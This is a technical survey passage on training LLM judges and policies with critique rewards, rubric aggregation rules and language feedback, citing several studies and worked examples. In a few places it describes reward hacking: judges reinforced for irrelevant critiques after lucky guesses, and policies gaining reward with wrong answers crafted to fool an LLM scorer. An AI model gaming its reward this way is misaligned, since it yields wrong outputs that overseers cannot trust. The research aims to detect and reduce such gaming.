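With two options, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the real difference between the responses in 40% of cases and otherwise writes an irrelevant critique and guesses. It chooses correctly in 40% + 30% = 70% of cases, and about 43% of those correct choices follow an irrelevant critique. If the judge had to produce an answer that a guess would get right only 1% of the time, that share would be about 1.5%. GRPO rewards the judge's output as a whole, so a lucky guess makes the irrelevant critique more likely.

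When Zhang and colleagues generated critiques to train GenRM, keeping only the critiques that ended in the right label still left many poor ones. They therefore gave the model that wrote the critiques a correct solution to compare against, then filtered by label.

Wang and colleagues measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. In one example, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct and chooses A for its better structure. A is the right choice, but the human critique prefers it because B contains historical errors. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. These shares may be somewhat too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human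 one closely enough, and a judge can make a sound point that the person left out. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that right answers very rarely followed from invalid reasoning.

### Rewarding the critique

The obvious remedy is to reward the critique too. Wang and colleagues give the judge −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for the wrong label and $1 + \lambda R_{\text{critique}}$ for the right one. $R_{\text{critique}}$ is 1 if the critique is similar enough to a human critique of the same pair, and 0 otherwise. To measure similarity, GPT-5 mini extracts the decisive arguments from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's arguments that the person also made with the share of the person's arguments that the judge found. Rewarding only the second share led the judge to write far too many criticisms.

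On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, this comparison agreed with their labels 86% of the time. When GPT-5 mini was asked directly whether each critique was correct, its answers agreed with the labels only 49% of the time. The sample is small, but the large gap suggests that having a human critique to compare against makes the task much easier for the model.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second model, continually updated as the judge changed, predicted the critique reward. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a judge trained without the critique reward. The paper gives an overall figure of 64.8%, but this doesn't match its seven individual results. The difference was larger when each judge supplied rewards for training another model.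 On a set of difficult chat prompts, the model trained with the critique-rewarded judge won 52% of comparisons, and the one trained with the other judge won 39%.

Li and colleagues object that this method reduces a human critique to a single number, the same loss of content that affects responses. Their system, EnGRICH, breaks the critique into points. One model writes up to five points that a good critique of the pair should make. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the quality of the critique is

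$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

For example, two matched points, one missing and one incorrect give $q = 4/7$, or about 0.57. The reward for a correct label is $1 + 0.5q$, which here is about 1.29.

EnGRICH also uses the marks when all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair choose the wrong response. Every reward is then 0, so GRPO has no difference in rewards to learn from. EnGRICH shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the marked points, but without the right label, and asks for a revision. If the revision chooses correctly, it replaces the failed attempt, and the rewards then differ.

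Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and tested two open models on seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the label only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, the method of Wang and colleagues had almost no advantage over rewarding the label alone. Li and colleagues ran that method with fewer human critiques and different base models, so their result casts doubt on how well the earlier one generalises but doesn't refute it. For Gemma, removing EnGRICH's critique reward raised the share of correct choices with flawed critiques from 17% to 26%. Accuracy fell most when the model that writes the points stopped learning after its initial training, averaging 66.7%, which is lower than the label-only judge's average.

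Both methods need a known right choice and some human critiques. Kim and colleagues need neither, because they judge a critique by what happens when a model acts on it. Their critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the model that wrote the answer revises it once for each critique. A judge then reads the prompt, the answer, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the model followed it, and whether that weakness improved. The judge's score, from 1 to 10, is the critic's GRPO reward.

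An improved revision alone is weak evidence that a critique was good, since a capable model may improve its answer while ignoring the advice. A convincing critique may also be useless if the model can't act on it. Kim and colleagues therefore compared their reward, TAISCORE, with rewards based only on the improvement or only on the critique's quality. They tested each critic on immediate revisions. They then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its improved revisions to its original answers, and scored the answers it wrote without a critique.

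| Critic | Gain from one revision | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without critic training | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Trained on improvement only | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Trained on critique quality only | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Trained with TAISCORE | +2.78 | 75.96 |

The advantage is clear for immediate revisions but shrinks to a third of a point after training. Training the critic and the writer alternately brought the final score to 76.72, perhaps because the critic could adapt as the writer's weaknesses changed.

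TAISCORE is itself a number that a judge gives after a written assessment, so it has the same limitations as any other score. It could reflect the preferences of its judge, gpt-oss-120B. Kim and colleagues checked this by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the critiques for 200 prompts, and the two judges chose the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts.

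## Rubrics: turning a list of criteria into a number

A rubric supplies the weights that were missing from the verdicts on summaries A, B and C. Before anyone reads a response, the rubric's author lists the criteria and decides how much each one counts. The judge then answers smaller questions, such as whether the summary mentions the side effects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls such yes-or-no criteria atomic. For analytic criteria, the judge gives a score on a scale.

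### Explicit and implicit aggregation

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by researchers at the company Scale AI, describes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. A rubric for the prompt $x$ consists of $k$ pairs $(w_j, c_j)$, where $w_j$ is a weight and $c_j(x, y)$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and the reward is the normalised weighted sum

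$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

With positive weights, the reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. The researchers weighted each criterion by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, a common mistake on that prompt.

Suppose the rubric for the trial summary treats accuracy as essential, side effects as important and readability as optional. The weights add up to 2.0.

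| Response | Accurate (1.0) | Side effects (0.7) | Readable (0.3) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Not met | Met | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| B | Met | Met | Not met | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| C | Not met | Met | Met | 0.50 | −1.16 |

Checking only the figures gave A and B the same advantage, and counting faults gave all three summaries an advantage of zero. The rubric gives each a different advantage. Training then makes B much more probable and C much less probable, but it hardly changes A's probability, because A's reward is close to the group's mean of 0.67. If the third summary had been a copy of B instead of C, A's advantage would have been −1.41. The weights fix A's reward, but how strongly training discourages A's omission also depends on the other responses in the group.

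Implicit aggregation leaves the arithmetic to the judge. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives one score from 1 to 10, which the training procedure rescales:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = f_\phi\left(x, y, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\right)$$

Here $d_j$ is the text of criterion $j$ and $f_\phi$ is the judge. Such a judge can treat a wrong dose as a fatal error and a wrong number of clinics as a trivial one, although both break the same rule about accuracy. Implicit aggregation also requires fewer judgements. With the paper's average of 7.5 criteria per rubric and 16 responses per prompt, it takes 16 judgements, while marking each criterion separately takes about 120. However, nobody can look up the weights or see how much each failure lowered the score.

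### What a weighted sum assumes

With weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, accuracy counts as much as the other two criteria together. Summary C, which is wrong but complete and readable, therefore ties with a summary that is accurate but neither complete nor readable. If the author decides that readability is important too, its weight rises to 0.7 and the total to 2.4. Summary C then scores 1.4/2.4, or 0.58, and the accurate summary scores 1.0/2.4, or 0.42, so training would favour the inaccurate one.

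In a weighted sum, a response can make up for any failing by meeting enough other criteria, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. A longer rubric gives the response more criteria to compensate with. A weighted sum prevents this only if the essential criterion's weight is larger than all the lesser weights combined.

One question in the medical data for *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, and recommending about 150 is one of the two essential ones. Under the category weights, a response that meets the other six criteria but recommends 500 would lose 1.0 out of 5.3 and score 0.81, even though the instructions for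 writing these rubrics say that a response missing an essential criterion is invalid.

Pitfalls cause a smaller problem. Under the same instructions, a pitfall describes the mistake itself and has a negative weight, whereas the experiments gave a positive weight to avoiding the mistake. Someone has to reverse the wording before applying a positive weight. Otherwise, the bicarbonate rubric's item "Does not mention the risks", with a weight of 0.9, would reward a response for omitting them.

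### Vetoes, priorities and products

Developers who don't want other criteria to make up for inaccuracy can choose another rule. A veto sets the reward to 0 if the response fails an essential criterion, and otherwise keeps the weighted sum. Strict priority compares responses on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. A multiplicative rule starts from 1 and multiplies by a factor for each failure, such as 0.2 for accuracy, 0.5 for side effects and 0.8 for readability. The table below applies these rules to the three summaries and to a fourth that is accurate but incomplete and hard to read.

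| Rule | A | B | C | Accurate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (1.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same sum with a veto on accuracy | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strict priority | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Multiplicative (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All criteria must hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The veto also affects summary A. In a group of A, B and C, the zero for C lowers the mean to 0.50 and raises A's advantage from −0.12 to 0.41. Training now makes A more probable, even though it omits the side effects. A veto therefore protects the criterion it covers but can weaken the pressure to meet the others.

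Strict priority is a weighted sum in which each weight exceeds the total of those below it, like the 4, 2 and 1 in the row above. With seven yes-or-no criteria, the largest weight would be 64 times the smallest. The criterion with the smallest weight can still matter a great deal under GRPO, because if all the responses in a group score the same on the first six criteria, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference on the seventh.

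With yes-or-no criteria, a multiplicative rule ranks responses exactly as a weighted sum would, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Three failures that each multiply the score by 0.5 give 0.125, which is worse than the 0.2 from a single failure on accuracy. Only a factor of 0 acts as a veto, because passing other criteria can't compensate for it.

Vetoes and all-or-nothing rules cause two practical problems. If every response in a group fails, all the rewards are 0, and GRPO gets no learning signal because it relies on differences in reward within the group. And if the judge wrongly marks one criterion as not met, the response loses its whole reward, whereas a sum would deduct only that criterion's share.

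Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule for criteria that depend on one another. Credit for using evidence well, for instance, means little if the evidence is false. Their system, GEAR, draws a graph for each rubric in which an arrow leads from a condition to the criterion that depends on it. Let $p_i$ be the judge's probability that the response meets criterion $i$. GEAR replaces it with

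$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \left( \hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of conditions for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if condition $j$ fails. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with $\hat{q}_i$ in place of the marks.

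Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a summary explains well how to take the drug, but only 30% sure that it gives the right dose. If the dose is a strong prerequisite, so that a wrong dose leaves the explanation only 20% of its credit, the explanation counts for 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. It would count for 0.9 in a plain sum, and for 0 under hard gating, which removes all credit if the condition appears to fail.

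### Rubrics against plain scores

The main experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* tested whether using a rubric helps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO separately on medical and science prompts, about 20,000 prompts each, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. Two baselines used Likert scores, which are ratings on a fixed scale, here 1 to 10. The judge saw only the prompt and the response in the direct baseline, and compared the response with a reference answer in the other.

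They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. It scored up to a relative 31% higher than the direct Likert baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. It did only slightly better than the version with reference answers. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

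GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so a model might have gained by learning which answers that judge scores highly. But the Likert baselines could have gained in the same way, and GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the training judge, the rubric raised the final score from 22.0% to 26.7%, while with the 14-billion-parameter version it changed the score by only 0.1 points.

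In another experiment, the researchers compared ways of writing the rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which already have rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct Likert score | 23.9% |
| Likert score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
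| Synthetic rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics and the best synthetic ones score about the same, although the test uses physicians' rubrics and could be expected to favour the human-written ones. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly outperforms comparison with a reference answer, but the table shows a gap of 0.3 points. A rubric alone or a reference alone adds about 8 points to the direct score, and using both adds 12.

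Splitting the judgement into specific questions apparently helps by itself. Rubrics written by Qwen-7B-Instruct without reference answers still led to a score of 31.9%, so passing on a stronger model's knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason rubrics work. The category labels seem to matter much less. In another test, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged.

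Later work tries to improve the criteria by revising them repeatedly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that training with its refined rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's reward by 150–160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier methods. These figures come from different rubrics, so they show mainly that the refined ones left the model more room to improve. The resulting models also did better on BiGGen Bench, a separate test, which is stronger evidence that the refined rubrics help.

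### Changing only the rule

If explicit and implicit aggregation use the same criteria, any difference between them comes from how the marks turn into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates this effect in medical training of Qwen3-4B. It measures coverage with HealthBench's rubrics for individual prompts, and appropriateness with criteria that physicians wrote about making the right decision for the patient. The appropriateness criteria were not used in training.

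| Model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each group of criteria as a single description and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The reward is still a weighted sum, but over two to five groups rather than individual criteria. Every change to the aggregation improved on the plain sum, but no rule restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Changing the weights did not help and gave a result of 25.3.

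The paper explains the difference by comparing how much reward the model gains from learning to meet one more criterion. In a group of three equally weighted criteria, a plain sum always adds a third of the group's weight, even if the response fails the other two. An all-or-nothing group adds the full weight multiplied by the chance that the response meets the other two, assuming the criteria are independent. This is 81% of the group's weight if the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, but 4% if it meets each only 20% of the time. With all-or-nothing scoring, the model therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished group than from meeting easy criteria across many groups.

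The effect of the plain sum varies by subject. Appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but rose by 16 points in writing. On ResearchQA, where breadth is part of the goal, the plain sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1. Letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another is reasonable when the criteria are separate merits.

Lv and colleagues found that hard gating scored below the plain sum on medical, writing and legal benchmarks with both of the models they trained, while GEAR scored well above the sum.

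| Model trained | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

They attribute the poor result for hard gating to judges' errors, since one wrong answer about a condition removes all the credit that depends on it. This fits with a further test of ProRubric, in which partial credit for each group gave an appropriateness score of 36.3, almost the same as all-or-nothing credit. Judging related criteria together seems to help, but making the rule strict adds little.

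*From Structure to Validity* (2026), a study of evaluation, however, found no consistent gain in accuracy from varying the weights and hierarchy while keeping the criteria and the judge's marks fixed. With one judge, a flat list with simple importance weights was the most accurate. With another, a further weighting method improved on that list by only 0.27 percentage points. But accuracy on existing responses is a weaker test than training. Two rules for combining marks can rank existing responses equally well and still reward different changes to them, and training produces responses that no one had when choosing the rule.

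*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that when a judge compares two responses on a whole rubric at once, each criterion's effect on the outcome is diluted. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the comparison gives on the order of $1/K^2$ as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about 2% for a rubric of seven. This is a good reason to judge criteria separately if the aim is to teach one skill at a time, but it doesn't show that a sum of separate marks is the best overall reward, and the medical results above suggest it isn't.

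### Equal weights, unequal influence

The weights on paper may differ from the weights in effect. Judges often return a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no, and they separate good responses from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between two averages:

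$$g_j = m_j^{+} - m_j^{-}$$

Here $m_j^{+}$ is the judge's mean score on responses that really meet criterion $j$, and $m_j^{-}$ is its mean score on those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is $w_j g_j$.

Suppose a judge has trouble checking figures, and gives accurate summaries an average accuracy score of 0.6 and inaccurate ones 0.4. It judges readability easily, averaging 0.9 on readable summaries and 0.1 on the others. The gains are 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for readability. The effective weights are therefore 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 for accuracy and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for readability, so the optional criterion counts for more than the essential one.

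Rescaling each criterion so that all the gains are equal made the rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it with a Mistral-7B judge, using the true labels to calculate the gains. The share of groups in which every response came out in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling also magnifies the judge's errors. In the example above, dividing the accuracy scores by 0.2 would make every error in them five times as large. Reducing the scores to yes or no did far worse, at 31.4%, because it produced many ties. Their own method keeps the continuous scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses, and it ranked responses better than the other methods they compared.

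### Combining rubrics with mechanical checks

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, and chose how to check each criterion separately. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge marks the remaining criteria. The reward is zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so meeting additional criteria can't make up for either.

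Across 15 benchmarks, this method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 after training on three different datasets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on the final answer alone. Yu and colleagues also built bad responses to test the scoring. When they removed the program and let the language model decide every criterion, accuracy on ordinary responses stayed about the same (95.3%, compared with 95.0%), but undeserved credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses without a final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses designed to fool the scorer.

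Other systems mix the two kinds of reward at the level of the whole response. *V-Rubrics* (2026) blends a rubric score with a reward for the final answer and treats a pitfall as a veto. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, an overall score and code that checks hard constraints. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a judge compares pairs of responses using criteria adapted to each pair, and separate checks cover whatever can be verified.

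Model developers report similar choices. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes separate rewards for verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. For written research reports, a judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an agent will observe after an action. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, for a maximum of 25. For part of the data, a program also gives a score of 0 or 25, which the developers call an objective anchor. They combine the judge's score and the program's score at a ratio of 9 to 1. If the ratio works as a pair of weights, the program has little effect on the reward, because a prediction that fails its check but gets full marks from the judge still earns 22.5 out of 25.

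### Do rubric rewards include verifiable rewards?

*Rubrics as Rewards* claims that its method subsumes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With a single criterion, the weighted sum equals that criterion's mark, $c_1$, and if $c_1$ compares the final answer with the known correct one, the result is a verifiable reward. The algebra is right, but it proves very little. The same argument would show that rubric rewards subsume thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because the formula allows $c_1$ to be any function that returns 0 or 1.

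In practice, the difference is who or what computes $c_1$. Suppose the only criterion is that the final answer is 34. A program that compares numbers gives every response ending in 42 a reward of 0. A judge may accept such a response $y$ with probability $f(y)$, which is then its expected reward. This probability depends on how the response is written. If it were the same for every wrong answer, say 5%, the judge would just be a noisier version of the program, and correct answers would still earn more on average. But in the test by Yu and colleagues with the program removed, the scorer gave undeserved credit to 7.1% of plausible wrong answers and 21.2% of those designed to fool it. A model can therefore raise its reward by exchanging one kind of wrong answer for another, a form of reward hacking that an exact comparison rules out.

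Yu and colleagues claim, more carefully, that their method reduces to verifiable rewards when every criterion is checkable and the step that extracts the answer doesn't use a trained model. Their usual extractor is a language model, and with it the rate of undeserved credit on the deceptive responses was 21.4% for the checkable criteria and 13.7% for the judged ones. The criteria differ, so these rates don't show which method is better, but they do show that a mechanical comparison can't correct a mistake made while reading the response.

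Removing the judge can also cause errors, because a strict program can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "one half" where it expects 0.5. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash found that language-model verifiers outperformed a standard program for comparing mathematical answers, by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks. How much a developer can rely on such a judge depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the strongest models marked rubric items well overall but were noticeably less reliable when the response was a long record of an agent writing code.

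## Language as evidence about a hidden reward

A learner can treat a judge's comments as evidence about a true reward that it never sees, called the latent reward, instead of turning the comments into the reward. The evidence here is comments on what the learner has done, though a designer's written instructions can also be evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Estimating a teacher's preferences

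In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with a two-player game. The learner has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher can see the values. After each round the teacher sends the learner a message, and the learner then plays a new level.

There are three colours and three shapes, so a list $w$ of nine hidden values describes the teacher's preferences. A program can play the learner by extracting two things from each message: a sentiment $\zeta$, which runs from −30 to 30, and a vector $f$ that records which kinds of object the message is about. It then assumes that

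$$\zeta = f^\top w + \text{noise}$$

and looks for the values of $w$ that best explain the sentiments so far. This is ordinary linear regression. The vector $f$ depends on the form of the message:

- Evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent", is about the objects the robot has just collected.
- Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", is about the objects in that corner.
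- Descriptive feedback, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued", is about the objects it names.

The program starts with an estimate of 0 for every value, a variance of 25, and a noise variance of 0.5. The remark about light-blue squares has a sentiment of 13, which moves the estimate for those squares to 12.7. Suppose the teacher instead writes "Keep it up excellent", with a sentiment of 17, after the robot has collected three pink squares and a yellow circle. The estimates become 19.8 for pink squares and 6.6 for yellow circles. The yellow circle may really have cost points, but the praise covers everything the robot collected. A later message such as "I think Yellow is bad" would lower that estimate. (The estimates can exceed 10 because the sentiment scale only roughly matches the points, but the robot only needs to know which collection is best.)

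Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 people to teach three versions of the program. Over ten rounds, the literal version described above averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, a neural network trained on games between people averaged 35.0%, and a "pragmatic" version averaged 42.8%. Human learners averaged 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores.

The pragmatic version adds two assumptions about teachers. If a message names an object without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", the program treats the message as praise. It also lowers its estimates for everything the message doesn't mention, since a teacher would presumably mention whatever is worth collecting. The second assumption suits this game, but if a reviewer lists only the faults in a summary, silence about the figures probably means they are right. The same message can therefore be evidence for different rewards,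 depending on what the learner assumes about the writer.

### Turning comments into labels

One sentiment can't represent a comment such as "the start is good, but the end is bad". Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, use a language model to work out which parts of the behaviour each comment is about. Their main experiment takes place on a grid, where an agent has to follow a path that only the human evaluators can see. Objects such as a clock and a couch serve as landmarks. After each attempt, the procedure is as follows:

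1. An evaluator writes a comment, such as "Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Go above the clock."
2. GPT-4o reads the comment, the agent's route and the positions of the landmarks, and labels individual squares 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it).
3. The labels update a reward model, which stores a probability for each square.
4. The agent takes the route with the highest estimated reward.

Each square starts at a probability of 0.5. A label of 1 raises it to 0.75, and a label of 0 then returns it to 0.5. If GPT-4o misreads one comment and gives a good square a 0, two correct labels bring the estimate to 0.625. Occasional misreadings therefore have a limited effect, but repeating the same misreading would make the estimate steadily worse.

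The experiment had 26 participants, and the agent received four comments in each run. Without guidance, people often wrote comments that GPT-4o couldn't use, such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", because the agent couldn't see the path or the star. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then gave evaluators short instructions to refer to steps and landmarks. With these instructions, 70.6% of the labels were correct, and the agent learned the exact path in 25.5% of runs. Rewarding the agent with the true value of every square it visited gave almost the same result, 25.0%. The agent never learned the exact path from unguided comments or from people's judgements of which of two routes was better.

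After one comment, the instructed version was ahead of the version with true rewards. An instruction such as "Go above the clock" can refer to a square the agent has never visited, while the true reward covers only the squares it has. By the fourth round, however, the version with true rewards was closer to the path on average.

The comment-based method also reduced errors much faster than a sentiment method that the paper attributes to Sumers and colleagues. However, the version the paper tested gives the whole route one score, so it treats every comment as evaluative. The comparison shows the value of linking comments to particular squares. The original sentiment method also did this, in a simpler way, with descriptive and imperative feedback.

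In both studies, the researchers chose the hidden reward themselves, so they could measure how closely the learner matched it. A summary of a drug trial has no known reward to compare against, and comments from several readers may not fit any single reward. Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional policy does not need to estimate a reward. A single evaluator's standard may also change. In another experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, where the task was to make a pattern on a Rubik's Cube, evaluators adapted their comments to the agent's progress. This helped the agent, but it means a comment may reflect what would help the agent next as well as how good the result is.

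### Hypotheses and a verifier

How much can a learner achieve if it never sees the reward? Xu and colleagues give a formal answer for what they call learning from language feedback. At each step $t$, an agent chooses an action $A_t$ from a finite set and receives a text $O_t$, drawn from an unknown distribution $f^*(A_t)$. It also earns a reward $r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1, which it doesn't see. Its regret after $T$ steps is the reward it has missed by not always taking the best action:

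$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( \max_a r^*(a) - \mathbb{E}[r^*(A_t)] \right)$$

An agent that falls 0.2 short at every step has a regret of 200 after 1,000 steps. If an agent learns, its regret should grow more slowly than $T$, so that its average shortfall approaches zero.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a text $\eta$ that describes the problem completely. In the trial example, a hypothesis might be "This patient is comfortable with technical language and mainly wants to know the side effects." Each hypothesis implies a reward function $r_\eta$ and a distribution of feedback $f_\eta$. The theory makes three assumptions:

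1. The agent can work out the reward function $r_\eta$ from any hypothesis, and the true hypothesis $\eta^*$ is in the set. In the example, the agent can tell how well each summary would suit the patient described.
2. The agent has a hypothesis verifier, a function $\ell(a, o, \eta)$ that returns 0 if feedback $o$ on action $a$ is consistent with hypothesis $\eta$, and a penalty of up to 1 otherwise.
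3. The feedback is unbiased. If $\eta$ is true, no other hypothesis has a lower penalty on average:

$$\eta \in \arg\min_{\eta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{O \sim f_\eta(a)}\left[\ell(a, O, \eta')\right] \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Unlike a judge, the verifier evaluates explanations of the feedback rather than the response. In the paper's example, an agent guesses the outcome of a coin toss and reads "match" or "miss". The coin's probability of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The verifier returns 1 if the feedback would be impossible under a hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. If the agent guesses heads and reads "match", the coin has landed heads, so the verifier rules out a probability of 0. It can't rule out 0.1 or 0.5, however often the agent plays, because both allow either outcome. A fuller comment, such as "miss—your guess was too optimistic; the coin seems tail-heavy", could also count against 0.5 if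 the verifier uses the extra words.

The third assumption allows the agent to misread individual comments, as long as the errors don't systematically favour a false hypothesis. If the true hypothesis can look worse than another by up to $\Delta$ on average, the regret bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}\,T$. The agent may then keep falling short by a fixed amount however many comments it reads.

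### How much the feedback reveals

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier actions. If one comment reveals the reward of every action, the dimension is one.

The formal definition uses an excess penalty, written $e_a(\eta \mid \eta')$. If $\eta'$ is true, this is the amount by which the average penalty of $\eta$, for feedback on action $a$, exceeds the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis can get. An action $a$ is $\epsilon$-transfer dependent on earlier actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ if any two hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ with

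$$e_{a_1}(\eta \mid \eta') + \cdots + e_{a_n}(\eta \mid \eta') \le \epsilon^2$$

imply rewards for $a$ that differ by at most $\epsilon$. In words, if the feedback on the earlier actions can barely distinguish two hypotheses, those hypotheses must nearly agree about the reward of $a$. Otherwise $a$ is independent of the earlier actions. The transfer eluder dimension, $\dim_{TE}$, is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, every action is $\epsilon'$-transfer independent of the ones before it.

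The paper's main example is a problem with a hidden solution of $L$ steps and a set $S$ of options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 10 options and 5 steps, the orders of magnitude are:

| Feedback | Dimension | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $O(\lvert S\rvert^L)$ | 100,000 |
| The position of the first wrong step | $O(\lvert S\rvert L)$ | 50 |
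| The correction of the first wrong step | $O(L)$ | 5 |
| The full solution | $O(1)$ | 1 |

If the feedback is only "wrong", the agent may have to try every combination. If the feedback is "The first mistake is in step 3", the agent knows the first two steps are right and has to try at most 10 options for the third. If the feedback also gives the correct option, the agent doesn't have to search for it and learns at least one correct step from each comment.

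Another example resembles a rubric. The agent has to find a hidden string of $L$ zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong. If the agent were rewarded only for the complete string, finding 20 digits could take about a million attempts. With the marks, the dimension is 1, because flipping the digits marked wrong gives the answer. An agent told only how many digits were right could find the string in about 20 attempts by changing one digit at a time. A numerical total would therefore keep most of the advantage that separate marks have over a pass-or-fail reward.

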